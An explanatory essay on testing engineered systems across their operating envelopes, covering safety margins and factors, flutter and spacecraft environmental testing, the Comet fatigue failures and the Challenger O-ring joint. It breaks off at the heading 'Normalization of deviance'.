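# Testing engineered systems across their full operating envelope, including off-nominal conditions

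## What an operating envelope is and why normal use does not test it

An operating envelope is the set of all combinations of conditions under which an engineered system should work. These include physical conditions, such as temperature, load, speed and vibration, and, for software, inputs, commands and sequences of events. Engineers test across the whole envelope because a system that performs well in ordinary use can still fail at the edge of the conditions its designers had in mind, or when several of those conditions coincide. The oldest methods come from structural and aerospace engineering. Software engineers later added their own, and developers of automated vehicles and AI models now face new forms of the same problem.

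The standard example of an operating envelope is an aircraft's flight envelope, a region on a chart of altitude against airspeed within which the aircraft must fly properly. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) gives an example for a take-off system, with airspeeds from zero to Mach 0.4 (four tenths of the speed of sound) and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. Most envelopes need many more than two variables. The paper groups them into environmental parameters such as wind and ice, operational parameters such as altitude, and system health parameters, which state whether the system must keep working after, say, a sensor has failed. Makers of automated vehicles call the written statement of such conditions an operational design domain. *Autonomous Advanced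 Aerial Mobility* (2023) uses "operating envelope" more narrowly than engineers generally do, to mean the limits within which an airline normally flies, and uses "flight envelope" for the limits that a manufacturer certifies.

### Margins and the tests that go with them

Nominal conditions are the expected ones. Off-nominal conditions are extremes, faults, out-of-range inputs and unexpected sequences of events. NASA's *Systems Engineering Handbook* advises designers to describe how a system will behave in both, and to note for each physical environment whether the system must keep working, may work less well, or need only survive. An off-nominal condition can therefore lie inside the envelope (a very cold day, a failed sensor that the design allows for) or outside it, where the system usually needs only to fail safely.

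A hypothetical hospital emergency generator has an operating envelope of −20 °C to 40 °C, no load to 100 kilowatts, and altitudes up to 1,500 metres above sea level. It must start within ten seconds of a power cut. A monthly trial run at 30 kilowatts on a mild day is nominal, while a start at −20 °C is off-nominal but still inside the envelope.

Design margin is the distance between the worst condition expected and the condition at which the system fails. If the generator stalls at 125 kilowatts, its design margin in load is 25 kilowatts. Newcomer and Bierbaum, in *A Framework and Taxonomy for the Design and Analysis of Margins*, written at Sandia National Laboratories, distinguish this from performance margin, which engineers measure inside the envelope. If the slowest start anywhere within the limits takes seven seconds, the performance margin is three seconds. To find a design margin,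 engineers push the system past its requirements until it fails. No two units fail at exactly the same point, so Newcomer and Bierbaum express the design margin as a level of confidence that a given share of units will fail only above the required limit.

A qualification test examines a design at levels beyond those expected in use. The generator's maker might run a prototype at 115 kilowatts and at −30 °C. An acceptance test is milder and checks each unit built for defects such as a loose hose or a bad weld, for example by running it at full load for two hours before delivery. NASA describes the practice for spacecraft this way: engineers qualify a design once, as long as it does not change, and run acceptance tests on every flight unit. A thousand successful acceptance tests therefore show that the factory builds the design faithfully, but add almost nothing to what the qualification test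 showed about the design itself.

Verification checks that a product meets its specification, and validation checks that it is fit for its real use. NASA phrases them as two questions: "Was the end product realized right?" and "Was the right end product realized?" Engineers usually verify under controlled conditions with instruments, and validate under realistic conditions with the people who will operate the system. A hospital generator that starts in nine seconds passes verification against a ten-second requirement. But it fails validation if the hospital's ventilators shut down after five seconds without power, and further testing against the specification would not reveal this.

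### Four kinds of off-nominal condition

The simplest kind is an extreme of one variable, like the start at −20 °C. Kaakai and colleagues call this an edge case, where exactly one parameter is at its highest or lowest permitted value. It is also the easiest to test, because an engineer can hold everything else steady and change only that parameter.

A rare combination of ordinary values is harder to find. Suppose the generator runs at 30 °C, at 1,000 metres and at 80 kilowatts. None of these values is near its limit, but warm, thin air gives an engine less oxygen and less cooling, and a heavy load demands more of both. Newcomer and Bierbaum describe a similar interaction in a weapon's safety switch, where heat raises both the voltage that reaches the switch and the resistance of the components inside it. They report that engineers nonetheless often measure design margin one condition at a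 time, and they consider "design margin" a misnomer for a figure that covers only one input. They also warn that the worst case may not lie at the extremes. Sorting conditions by their distance from the boundary does not help find such cases. In the scheme of Kaakai and colleagues, a corner case still involves extreme values, so a troublesome combination of moderate values would apparently count as nominal.

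Faults inside the system are another kind of off-nominal condition. If a stuck sensor shows that the generator's engine is cold when it is hot, running the generator becomes dangerous even in otherwise normal use. *Off Nominal Testing*, a page in NASA's software engineering handbook, describes how testers can create faults deliberately through fault injection, by corrupting a program's data or simulating a failed memory request or network connection while the program runs.

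The description of an envelope can also omit an event, such as mains power returning for two seconds while the generator is connecting and then failing again. Or it can omit a variable, so that every listed variable has an acceptable value while something unlisted, such as volcanic ash in the air intake, does the damage. Kaakai and colleagues use the word "novelty" for a condition that falls inside the envelope as written but would have fallen outside if the description had included one more parameter. The written limits can also be wrong. In their take-off example, heavy cargo aircraft can often exceed Mach 0.4 during the take-off phase, so designers who had meant to include such aircraft would discover the missing requirement only in service.

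NASA concedes that engineers cannot feasibly list every cause of off-nominal behaviour, and that they often treat the subject as an afterthought, with vague or missing requirements. Fuzz testing, which feeds a program large amounts of random and often invalid data, is a partial remedy. It can produce an event that no one imagined, but only if random inputs can represent that event, which they cannot do for ash in the air intake.

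### Testing what a system must refuse to do

Most tests check that a function works when needed. NASA's guidance also covers "must not work" functions, which a system must never perform at the wrong time. A hospital's backup generator, for example, must supply the hospital during a power cut but must not feed electricity back into the street cables while a repair crew is handling them.

NASA's *Software Safety Analysis* illustrates must-work and must-not-work functions with a spacecraft's solar array. Flight software that fails to open the array has failed at a must-work function. Software that opens it by accident, perhaps while the array is still folded inside the rocket's nose, has performed a must-not-work function, so the same mechanism needs two sets of tests with opposite passing results. The software opens the array 30 seconds after two of three break wires indicate that the nose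 covering has separated. The power unit ignores the command unless the vehicle is already in a preparatory state. One test simulates a computer restart during ascent and passes if the array's motor controllers are unpowered after the restart.

The two duties conflict. A trigger that fires when any one of several signals is present makes the array more likely to open both when it should and when it should not. Requiring all the signals together makes both less likely. A team that tests only for successful deployment will tend to favour the looser trigger, which will do better on those tests.

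NASA's *Safety-Critical Software Design Requirements* turns the idea into rules that a tester can check. Software must reject out-of-sequence commands if obeying them could cause a hazard, it must check the integrity of its inputs, and no single software event may trigger an identified hazard. Engineers can generate tests for out-of-sequence commands systematically by modeling the program as a set of states and listing the commands permitted in each. A tool then writes a test for every command that a state does not permit. The program should normally do nothing in response. Testers from the Fraunhofer Center for Experimental Software Engineering applied a related pattern to a NASA messaging system by adding a message to a queue, removing it, and then trying to remove it again. NASA records that the system could deliver the same message twice when the two removals came close together.

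### Between the tests and beyond them

Nobody can test every point in an envelope, so engineers infer behaviour at untested points from results at tested ones. This is interpolation when the untested point lies within the range of the tests, and extrapolation when it lies outside. NAFEMS, an association for engineering simulation, describes the equivalent practice for computer models, in which analysts compare the model with experiments at several points and assume that its error elsewhere in the region those points span resembles its error at neighbouring test points.

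A small calculation shows why predictions are safer between tested conditions than beyond them. Suppose the generator starts in four seconds at 20 °C and in six seconds at 0 °C. A straight line through these results predicts five seconds at 10 °C, seven at −10 °C and eight at −20 °C. If h is the gap between the two test temperatures and M is the greatest curvature (second derivative) of the true relationship, the error at 10 °C, midway between the tests, is at most Mh²/8. The limit rises to 3Mh²/8 at −10 °C, which is just as close to the nearest test but outside the tested range. At −20 °C it is Mh², eight times the limit at 10 °C.

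With M at 0.01 seconds per degree squared, the prediction for 10 °C is accurate to within half a second. The prediction for −10 °C could be wrong by 1.5 seconds and the one for −20 °C by four, so a start at −20 °C might take twelve seconds and miss the requirement. A test at 10 °C that agreed with the line would make us fairly confident about the whole range from 0 °C to 20 °C, but performance at −20 °C would be considerably less certain even after a good result at −10 °C.

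All of this assumes that behaviour changes smoothly. *Consistent Validation for Predictive Methods in Spatial Settings* (2024) states a version of this assumption for predictions across geographic space: |e(s) − e(s′)| ≤ L·d(s, s′), meaning that the average errors at two places s and s′ differ by no more than a constant L times the distance d between them. A check in one place is informative about another only if some condition like this holds. A point between two tests is never more than half the gap from the nearest one, but beyond the last test the distance grows without limit, and the guarantee weakens as it does.

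*Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* (2024) shows that ordinary smoothness is enough for interpolation, but extrapolation also requires the assumption that the curve's derivatives do not change unexpectedly outside the data. The generator might violate this assumption in the cold, because diesel fuel forms wax that can clog a filter, and starts above freezing would not reveal the problem. Engineers met the same difficulty in the Challenger accident of 1986, when a rocket joint was colder at launch than it had been in tests. When analysts must predict beyond the tested region and cannot run full-scale experiments there, NAFEMS points to tests of components and subsystems as additional evidence, because the main unknown is whether the model's physical assumptions still hold.

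A system's behavior can also change abruptly between two tested conditions. Fluid flow changes from laminar to turbulent, and a program that handles the values 99 and 101 correctly can crash at 100 because a single comparison in the code sends that value down a different path. Successful tests on both sides of an untested value are therefore much weaker evidence for software than for a steel beam.

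With several variables, it is hard even to tell interpolation from extrapolation. Suppose the generator is tested cold with a light load, hot with a light load, and cold with a heavy load. These tests cover both temperatures and both loads, but the combination of hot and heavy lies outside the triangle that the three points form, so any claim about it is an extrapolation.

### Ten variables, and the limits of experience

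When tests leave out the extremes of each variable's range, the share of the envelope they miss grows quickly with the number of variables. If the variables vary independently and the tests stay within the middle 90% of each range, they can reach 90% of the envelope's volume with one variable, 81% (0.9²) with two, and about 35% (0.9¹⁰) with ten.

In about 39% of the envelope exactly one variable lies in its outer tenth, and in about 26% two or more do. A programme that takes each variable to its limits in turn, with the other nine in their middle ranges, would never enter that 26%. Testing every combination of highest and lowest values would take 2¹⁰, or 1,024, tests. Software engineers later reduced the number of tests by using compact test sets called covering arrays.

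Volume is a crude measure because a system does not spend equal time in every part of its envelope. That is also why years of trouble-free service are a poor substitute for tests. If each of the ten variables stays in its middle 90% for 99% of the time, independently of the others, all ten are there together about 90% of the time, so about nine tenths of operating experience comes from the same 35% of the volume. Any two particular variables are in their outer tenths together for one hour in 10,000, or about one hour in every fourteen months of continuous running. Real conditions are seldom independent, and the links between them can make extremes coincide more often. An ice storm brings down power lines and sends patients to hospital, so the generator has to run in severe cold and under heavy load on the same night, after years of monthly trials in mild weather.

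Test pilots deliberately look for an aircraft's limits. *How to Train your Space Tester* (Nayak, Straight and colleagues, 2022) describes how a flight-test programme begins in the "heart of the envelope", where an aircraft's behaviour is predictable, and expands outward towards the design limits. Each step is a short extrapolation that is checked against the next result. Satellite operators, by contrast, rarely go beyond basic checks once a spacecraft is in orbit, because they cannot repair it. The paper compares this to testing an F-16 fighter at 300 knots, discovering in service that it becomes unstable at 310, and then keeping it below 280 for the rest of its life, even though it might be capable of 600.

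Such caution hides unused capability as well as weakness. Two of the paper's four authors took part in extensive tests on a satellite at the end of its life. Two days before it burned up over the Pacific, they found that it could safely have taken 35% more images throughout its mission.

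## Testing beyond expected loads: structures, aircraft and spacecraft before 1986

The simplest way to test a structure beyond ordinary use is to overload it before anyone depends on it, which engineers call proof loading. In the nineteenth century, railway inspectors ran heavy locomotives onto new bridges and measured how far the girders sagged. Boiler makers filled each new boiler with water and pumped it up to perhaps one and a half times its working pressure. Because water barely compresses, it stores little energy, so a boiler that splits during the test leaks instead of exploding. Makers of pressure vessels still use this method.

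A proof load reveals only weaknesses to the kind of load that the testers apply. In February 1878 a government inspector, Major-General Hutchinson, spent three days of good weather running locomotives over the new Tay Bridge in Scotland at up to 40 miles an hour. He found its stiffness satisfactory, but added that he would like to come back and watch a train cross in a high wind. In December 1879 the bridge fell in a gale, killing everyone on the train that was crossing it. The locomotives had pressed down on the girders, so the test did not show whether the bridge could withstand the sideways force of wind, for which its designer had made no special allowance.

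### The factor of safety

A bridge builder who is unsure of the loads can add iron, but extra weight reduces an aircraft's range or payload, so aviation needed an agreed figure for spare strength. The rules for large aircraft set the ultimate load by multiplying the limit load, the largest load that engineers expect in service, by a factor of safety of 1.5. At limit load the structure may flex but must not suffer harmful permanent deformation. At ultimate load it may bend permanently, but it must hold for at least three seconds, according to SKYbrary's *Ultimate Load*.

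The safety factor of 1.5 came from US military practice rather than from a calculation. *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*, by Zipay, Modlin and Larsen, traces its history. In the early 1920s, designers used fixed loads for a few manoeuvres and a nominal factor of 2.0, and they had little ability to predict the forces on wings and tails. The Army Air Corps adopted 1.5 in 1930, at first only for tails, and made it a formal design requirement in March 1934. By then, aircraft whose designs implied a factor of about 1.5 were flying safely.

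The number probably did not come from the properties of aluminium, as a popular explanation holds. That explanation takes it to be the ratio of the stress that breaks the metal to the stress that permanently deforms it, and one common alloy did have a ratio of 1.55. But the Air Corps had already chosen its factor for tails when it began to use that alloy, and the other metals and woods of the period had ratios from 1.25 to 1.85.

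Zipay and two colleagues, who worked on spacecraft structures at NASA, wrote their history of the factor of safety because they kept meeting engineers who expected too much of it. The factor covers loads above the limit, the extra bending those loads cause, and parts that are slightly thinner than the analysis assumed but still within tolerance. It does not cover mistakes in the analysis, poor design, weak material or misdrilled holes. Engineers account for variation in materials separately, by using statistically conservative strength values. The three engineers regard it as luck if the spare strength saves an aircraft with a manufacturing fault.

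Aircraft occasionally meet loads above their design limit. In 1966 a gust far beyond that limit broke up a BOAC Boeing 707 over Gotemba, Japan. In 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747SP fell 30,000 feet in under two and a half minutes, and the people on board experienced up to 5 g before the captain regained control. Designers of large aircraft usually take 2.5 g as the limit, which makes the ultimate value 3.75 g, so the 747SP survived more than its rules required. It may have survived partly because it had burned off much of its fuel, since the wings of a lighter aircraft carry less load at a given g.

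In February 2006, Airbus bent the wings of a full-size A380 airframe upwards until they broke, at 1.45 times limit load (the largest load expected in service). The requirement was 1.5 times limit load, so the wings fell about 3% short. Airbus added about 30 kilograms of reinforcement and showed by calculation that the strengthened wing would meet the requirement. Regulators accepted this without a second destructive test, which was reasonable because the calculation only had to extend a measured result by a few per cent.

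Spacecraft generally use a lower factor, 1.4. Zipay and colleagues trace it to a US Air Force study for the booster of the X-20, a planned spaceplane. Engineers there combined it with a separate factor of 1.1 against permanent deformation. NASA kept the 1.4 but lowered the deformation factor to 1.0. Going from 1.5 to 1.4 saves only about 4% of structural weight, and NASA compensated for the lost strength with other controls, such as adjusting a rocket's ascent on the day of launch to limit loads.

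Some spacecraft engineers also came to treat a safety factor of 2.0 as a substitute for testing. Zipay and colleagues call this unacceptable, because a larger factor cannot correct an analysis that is wrong about where the load goes. Spare strength also does not guarantee that a structure will perform its other functions. In a 1977 burst test, the joints of a Space Shuttle booster case opened slightly under pressure, a weakness that later contributed to the Challenger accident.

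### What a margin buys when load and strength both vary

A factor of safety does not determine how likely a part is to fail, because load and strength both vary. Let L be the load on a part and S its strength. Suppose L and S follow independent normal (bell-shaped) distributions, with means μL and μS and standard deviations σL and σS. The part fails when D = S − L is below zero.

The difference between two independent normal variables is itself normal. Its mean is μS − μL. Its variance is σS² + σL², since uncertainty in either quantity adds to uncertainty in the difference. Zero therefore lies (μS − μL)/√(σS² + σL²) standard deviations below the mean of D, and the probability of failure is

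P = Φ(−(μS − μL)/√(σS² + σL²)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

If the load is 100 ± 10 and the strength is 150 ± 15, in any units, the standard deviation of their difference D is √(225 + 100), or about 18. The mean difference of 50 is therefore 2.77 standard deviations, and the probability of failure P is about 0.28%, or one in 360. The average strength in this example is 1.5 times the average load, whereas aviation's factor is applied to a limit load near the top of the load range.

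In the same model, proof loading makes failures in service less likely. If the maker loads every part to 120, about 2.3% break and are scrapped. The chance that a surviving part fails in service drops from 0.28% to 0.05%, provided that the test does not damage the survivors.

The answer depends heavily on the spreads, which engineers often estimate from few measurements. The averages below stay at 100 and 150 throughout.

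| Standard deviation of load | Standard deviation of strength | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 0.28% |
| 10 | 20 | 1.3% |
| 20 | 15 | 2.3% |
| 15 | 22.5 | 3.2% |

Both spreads are 50% larger in the last row than in the first, and failures are almost twelve times as frequent. The failure probability also depends on whether load and strength are independent. Heat, for example, might both raise the load and weaken the part. If the correlation between load and strength is −0.5, the original spreads give a failure probability of 1.1%, about four times the figure for independent variables.

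Using a normal curve creates a further difficulty. Thirty strength measurements locate the middle of a distribution and give a fair idea of its width, but few or none of them will lie in the tail where failures occur. Any probability read from the tail of the fitted curve is therefore an extrapolation. Newcomer and Bierbaum warn that such estimates are extremely sensitive to the choice of distribution. Statistical tests help little with this choice, because they can reject a curve that fits badly but cannot measure how good an acceptable one is, and with few data they will accept several.

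The logistic distribution, for example, resembles the normal but has heavier tails. If D follows it with the same mean and standard deviation, the probability of failure is 0.65% instead of 0.28%. An engineer who knows only the mean and standard deviation, and assumes nothing about the distribution's shape, can rule out only probabilities above 11.5% (from Cantelli's inequality, P ≤ 1/(1 + z²), with z = 2.77).

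Zipay and colleagues offer a simplified model in which every airframe has exactly its ultimate strength and loads vary normally around zero. If the limit load is three standard deviations from zero, a safety factor of 1.5 puts failure at 4.5 standard deviations, with a probability of about 3 in a million. A factor of 1.4 puts it at 4.2, with a probability of about 13 in a million. The model is useful for comparing the two factors, but its absolute probabilities are much less reliable because the choice of distribution matters more further from the mean. A logistic curve gives nearly 300 in a million at 4.5 standard deviations.

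### Speed, load factor and flutter

The load a pilot can impose on an aircraft depends on its speed. Engineers show this on a diagram of load factor against airspeed, where the load factor n is lift divided by weight and equals 1 in level flight. A wing's maximum lift grows with the square of speed, so the highest possible load factor is n = (V/Vs)², where V is the airspeed and Vs is the stall speed in level flight. An aircraft with a stall speed of 120 knots must fly at about 190 knots or faster to reach 2.5 g. Below that speed, a pilot who pulls up too hard stalls the wing before overloading it.

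Above 190 knots the wing could produce more than 2.5 g, so the top edge of the diagram becomes a flat line at the structural limit. A similar boundary, often at −1 g, applies to downward loads. The right-hand edge is the design dive speed. Engineers also add lines for gust loads, which rise with speed because a given upward gust adds more lift to a faster aircraft.

The corners need separate analysis even where they share a load factor. At 2.5 g the total lift is the same at 190 knots as at dive speed, but the wing meets the air at a steep angle at 190 knots and a shallow one at dive speed, and the air twists it differently. The diagram also changes with weight and altitude.

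Engineers can test strength along the top edge on the ground, using jacks. The right-hand edge is harder to test because of flutter, an oscillation in which a wing or tail bends and twists, drawing energy from the airflow. At low speed the air damps vibration. As the aircraft approaches its flutter speed, the damping falls to zero, and beyond that speed a small disturbance can grow until it tears the structure apart, sometimes within seconds. Test pilots therefore need to determine the flutter speed without reaching it.

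In 1935 the German engineer von Schlippe proposed shaking an aircraft in flight at progressively higher speeds and watching for a sharp rise in vibration amplitude as a warning of flutter. German engineers used the method successfully on several aircraft, until a Junkers Ju 90 fluttered and crashed during tests in 1938. Their instruments and means of shaking the aircraft were crude, and the warning could come too late.

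Modern flight testers work in smaller steps and make a prediction before each one. In *The Right Stuff for AI*, O'Connor draws on his experience as an Air Force flight test engineer to describe how testing usually begins, with taxi tests at low and then high speed, followed by a first flight that is often just one circuit around the airfield. To test for flutter, engineers first shake the parked aircraft to measure its natural frequencies and correct their computer model. They then use the model to predict how quickly vibrations should die away at each speed. In flight, the pilot taps the controls or a small device shakes the wing, and sensors record the decay. If one peak has height x₁ and the next x₂, the damping ratio is roughly ln(x₁/x₂)/2π, so peaks that shrink by 22% per cycle mean a damping ratio of about 4%.

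Suppose that a team measures damping of 5% at 300 knots and 4% at 350. A straight line through these values predicts 3% at 400 knots and zero at 550, the speed at which flutter would begin. The aircraft's design dive speed is 450 knots, and US rules require freedom from flutter up to 15% beyond that, or about 517 knots, so the aircraft seems to comply. But when the pilot flies at 400 knots, the measured damping is 2.4%. A line through the last two results reaches zero at 475 knots, which is below the required 517.

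The team should stop there, even though the aircraft still damps its vibrations well. The disagreement shows that the prediction is wrong, and the next step would rely on it. Had the pilot gone straight from 350 to 500 knots, the aircraft might have passed its flutter speed before anyone had reason to doubt the prediction. Small steps do not guarantee safety, because damping can collapse over a narrow range of speed. Engineers therefore also watch whether the frequencies of bending and twisting move towards each other as their model predicts.

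Engineers cover the last 15% by calculation rather than having pilots fly it. They trust the calculation because they have checked the model at every lower speed. The results also set limits for ordinary pilots, and O'Connor notes that even test pilots do not stay long at the edge of the envelope.

### Heat, vacuum and vibration on the ground

A spacecraft vibrates most violently in the first minutes of its only launch, so engineers cannot approach those conditions gradually in flight. Instead, they reproduce them on the ground, with an added margin, using a shaker table or a loud acoustic chamber. To simulate orbit, they heat and cool the spacecraft in a vacuum chamber, because electronics that air keeps cool during a bench test can overheat in a vacuum. NASA requires thermal tests to simulate the worst hot and cold conditions of the flight and uses the results to check the computer model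 of the spacecraft's temperatures.

NASA Goddard's *General Environmental Verification Standard (GEVS) for GSFC Flight Programs and Projects* (2021) assumes that a project will build one payload, test it to qualification levels and then fly it. Engineers call such a payload a protoflight unit. Goddard customarily tests it to 10 °C beyond the predicted temperature extremes, and acceptance-tests later copies to 5 °C beyond them. A box with predicted extremes of −10 °C and 40 °C would therefore run from −20 °C to 50 °C in its protoflight test and from −15 °C to 45 °C in an acceptance test.

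For random vibration, the usual margin is 3 decibels above the expected flight level. This doubles the power of the vibration and raises the typical acceleration by a factor of √2, for example from 10 g to about 14 g. Engineers shake a protoflight unit, which will later fly, for one minute in each direction, and a unit built only for testing for two minutes. The shorter test preserves some of the protoflight unit's fatigue life.

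Engineers add these margins to a prediction, so an error in the prediction can leave the margin too small. The NASA handbook *Dynamic Environmental Criteria* (Himelblau, Kern and colleagues, 2001) treats the maximum expected environment as a statistical estimate that must allow for differences between flights and between places on the structure. A prediction can also be wrong about a load's frequency as well as its size. Zipay and colleagues report that on the first Space Shuttle flight, in 1981, the pressure wave from booster ignition had a higher frequency than expected, matched the orbiter's own bending frequency and buckled a strut near the nose. Testing with a few extra decibels at the expected frequency might not have revealed the problem. NASA used water to suppress the wave on later launches.

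Under its 2020 launch rule, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires commercial rocket operators to demonstrate that each safety-critical system works "at conditions beyond its predicted operating environments" (section 450.143). Tests must be severe enough to allow for design tolerances, manufacturing differences and uncertainty about the environment. Even acceptance tests should go somewhat beyond normal operation, though not far enough to damage flight hardware. Operators must also measure conditions in flight to check their predictions, much as flutter engineers do after each step.

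The section exempts systems whose hazards to the public are already extremely remote. Certain flight safety systems fall under a separate rule that requires a design reliability of 0.999 at 95% confidence. The FAA also declined to apply the section to software, for which a predicted environment and fault tolerance mean something different. *FAA proposes three changes to commercial launch safety rules* (Jspace News, 2026) describes proposed amendments on flight abort, casualty calculations and reentry, which would not change this requirement. However, *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules* (Ryan, 2026) reports that a broader licensing overhaul is due in 2027.

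### The Comet

A severe test can also change the object being tested, as happened with the de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner. Its cabin held air at 8.25 pounds per square inch above the pressure outside, so the metal skin stretched and relaxed on every flight. Repeated loads far below a metal's strength can start cracks and make them grow, which engineers call fatigue. Designers came to calculate a "safe life", which TU Delft's *Design philosophies* (2018) defines as the number of flights or hours during which strength is unlikely to fall below its design value.

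De Havilland tested a section of Comet fuselage at up to twice the working pressure to show that it was strong enough. The same section then lasted about 16,000 cycles at working pressure in a fatigue test, which seemed to leave a very large margin over the life of an airliner. In January 1954 a Comet broke up near Elba after 1,290 pressurised flights, and in April another broke up near Naples after about 900.

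Investigators at the Royal Aircraft Establishment in Farnborough put a third Comet in a water tank and repeatedly pressurized and depressurized its cabin to simulate flights. The cabin burst after the equivalent of about 3,060 flights, including 1,230 that the aircraft had actually flown. The investigators concluded that de Havilland's test specimen had lasted longer because it had earlier been subjected to overpressure.

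As a simplified example, suppose that the metal at the corner of a window yields at a stress of 300 megapascals, and that working pressure produces 250 there. Twice the working pressure would produce 500 if the metal stayed elastic, but it yields at 300 and stretches permanently. When the pressure is released, the surrounding metal springs back and squeezes the stretched corner. The stress there falls by the full 500, from 300 to −200, which is compression. The next time working pressure is applied, the stress rises by 250, to only 50.

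In an aircraft that was never subjected to the overpressure, the stress at the same corner rises from 0 to 250 on every flight. In the test specimen, it rose from −200 to 50. The change in stress is the same, but the specimen's corners were damaged far less because cracks start and grow mainly while the metal is in tension.

The overpressure may not account for the whole difference. Fatigue lives vary widely even between similar structures, and the three Comets that had only flown or been through the tank failed after 900 to 3,060 flights. Even without the overpressure, a single specimen would have been weak evidence about the shortest life in a fleet. But the overpressure biased the test to dangerously overstate fatigue life. Both tests gave accurate results for what they measured. The fuselage could hold twice its working pressure, and that specimen did last 16,000 cycles. De Havilland's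 mistake was to apply the fatigue result to aircraft that had not been through the overpressure test.

If the company had given every new Comet the same overpressure, the specimen would have represented the fleet much better. In other structures, an overload starts a crack or uses up fatigue life, so units that survive a severe test are worse than untested ones. Manufacturers of large aircraft now generally use one airframe for the static strength test and another for the fatigue test.

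## Challenger, 1986: a rocket joint launched colder than its tests

On 28 January 1986 the Space Shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, and its seven crew members died. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in the right-hand solid rocket booster and weakened the fuel tank beside it. The air temperature at launch was 36°F (2°C), 15°F colder than at any earlier launch, and the coldest part of the joint was at about 28°F (-2°C). The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident blamed a joint design that was too sensitive to several factors, including temperature, the dimensions of the parts and the effects of reuse. Nobody had tested the joint under the combination of conditions present that morning.

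### How the joint should have sealed

Each booster was a steel tube about 12 feet across. The contractor, Morton Thiokol, built it in segments, which workers stacked at the launch site and connected at three "field joints" per booster. The lower rim of each segment, the tang, slotted into a U-shaped groove, the clevis, on top of the segment below, and steel pins held the two together. Two rubber O-rings, each 0.28 inches thick, ran around the joint between the tang and the inner leg of the clevis. Putty filled the space between the segments' insulation to keep hot gas away from the O-rings.

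The O-rings relied on the motor's pressure to seal. At ignition, the rising pressure would push the putty outwards and compress the air ahead of it. The air would then force the primary ring across its groove and into the gap between tang and clevis. If the primary ring failed, the secondary ring behind it was supposed to seal in the same way.

All of this had to happen within a fraction of a second, because the gap widened as the pressure rose. The Commission calculated that the gap in the joint that failed could grow by 0.029 inches at the primary ring and 0.017 inches at the secondary, and that it had almost finished growing after 0.6 seconds. A ring that had not yet moved into place had to spring back from its squashed shape quickly enough to follow the metal. Cold rubber springs back slowly; a compressed O-ring at 75°F was five times more responsive than one at 30°F.

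### The burst test and the 1980 review

In 1977 Thiokol filled a booster case with water and raised the pressure to about one and a half times that of a firing motor. The case was strong enough to hold. Engineers had also attached instruments to a port between the two O-rings. Their analysis predicted that the tang and clevis would bend towards each other under pressure and squeeze the rings harder. According to the Commission, the instruments showed that they bent apart instead, opening the joint by as much as 0.052 inches at the primary ring. Engineers called this effect joint rotation.

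After the test, Thiokol did not think that joint rotation would cause significant problems and scheduled no further tests of it. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, disagreed. Leon Ray wrote in October 1977 that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". The Commission found no reply to a January 1979 Marshall memorandum, drafted by Ray, reporting that the secondary ring could lose contact with the metal altogether.

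In May 1980 a committee reviewing the Shuttle's fitness to fly asked NASA for full-scale tests of the field joint, including motor firings with the propellant at average temperatures from 40 to 90°F. It also asked for a burst test with one O-ring removed, because one of the two rings had leaked in an earlier burst test. Committee members noticed that the routine leak check, which pumped gas between the rings, pushed the primary ring the wrong way, so at ignition it would have to cross its groove before it could seal.

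NASA replied that its existing and planned tests satisfied the intent of these requests. It cited laboratory tests, burst tests and seven static firings, in which engineers run a motor while it is fixed to the ground. The committee accepted the certification in September 1980.

The Commission's own table partly supports NASA's reply. It gives joint temperatures of 40, 45 and 49°F for three of those seven firings, and records no O-ring damage in any of them. But Thiokol assembled and fired these motors lying on their sides, whereas flight motors stand upright. Assembling them that way disturbed the putty, so workers smoothed it before the 40-degree firing. In flight, jets of hot gas reached the rings through holes in the putty. The firings therefore covered temperatures down to 40°F only for joints with unusually good putty.

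The Commission concluded that the certification programme was inadequate because nobody had required the qualification motor to match the flight configuration. A motor that met the committee's request exactly would still have been at least 12 degrees warmer than the coldest part of Challenger's joint.

### A margin of 5%

On the second Shuttle flight, in November 1981, hot gas burned 0.053 inches off a primary O-ring. Neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected the gas to touch the rings. After more damage in February 1984, Thiokol calculated that a jet of gas through the putty could remove at most 0.090 inches. In a laboratory test, a ring with 0.095 inches missing had sealed at 3,000 pounds per square inch, about three times the motor's operating pressure. NASA approved further flights on that basis.

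Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, later told the Commission that the margin was "a factor of two and a half". He divided the deepest erosion a ring had survived in a test, by then 0.125 inches, by the deepest yet seen on a field joint in flight, 0.053 inches. But engineers measure design margin from the worst condition expected, which was 0.090 inches of erosion. When managers first accepted the damage, tests had demonstrated 0.095 inches, a margin of about 5%. The later 0.125-inch test raised the margin to 39%.

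Both figures depended on a calculation of the worst case, which a flight in April 1985 contradicted. A primary ring in one of the nozzle joints, which had a similar pair of seals, lost 0.171 inches, more than the predicted maximum and more than any ring had survived in the tests. The calculation was based on the assumption that the ring would seal before a jet of gas hit it, but this ring never sealed, so gas flowed around it for longer.

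Managers blamed the leak check. They reasoned that at 100 pounds per square inch the putty could hold the pressure and hide a faulty ring, so they raised the check on nozzle joints to 200. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested that the failed prediction should also have cast doubt on the analysis of the field joints. Mulloy answered that those joints already received the stronger check, which guaranteed that their rings could seal. His argument was reasonable for faulty rings, but it did not cover a sound ring that was too cold to move in time. The full-scale tests on damaged rings had all taken place at ordinary temperatures.

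In an appendix to the Commission's report, Richard Feynman, a physicist and Commission member, rejected the safety-factor calculation. The design did not allow for any erosion, so erosion meant that something had gone wrong, and surviving it did not demonstrate a safety factor. He compared the O-rings to a bridge beam that cracks a third of the way through under a load it was supposed to carry undamaged. The fact that the bridge is still standing does not show that it has a safety factor of three.

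Even granting Feynman's objection, the tests on damaged rings showed how much rubber a warm ring could lose and still seal. But engineers can rely on a factor of safety only if they understand how the part carries its load, and the Commission found that neither NASA nor Thiokol fully understood how the joint sealed.

### Normalization of deviance

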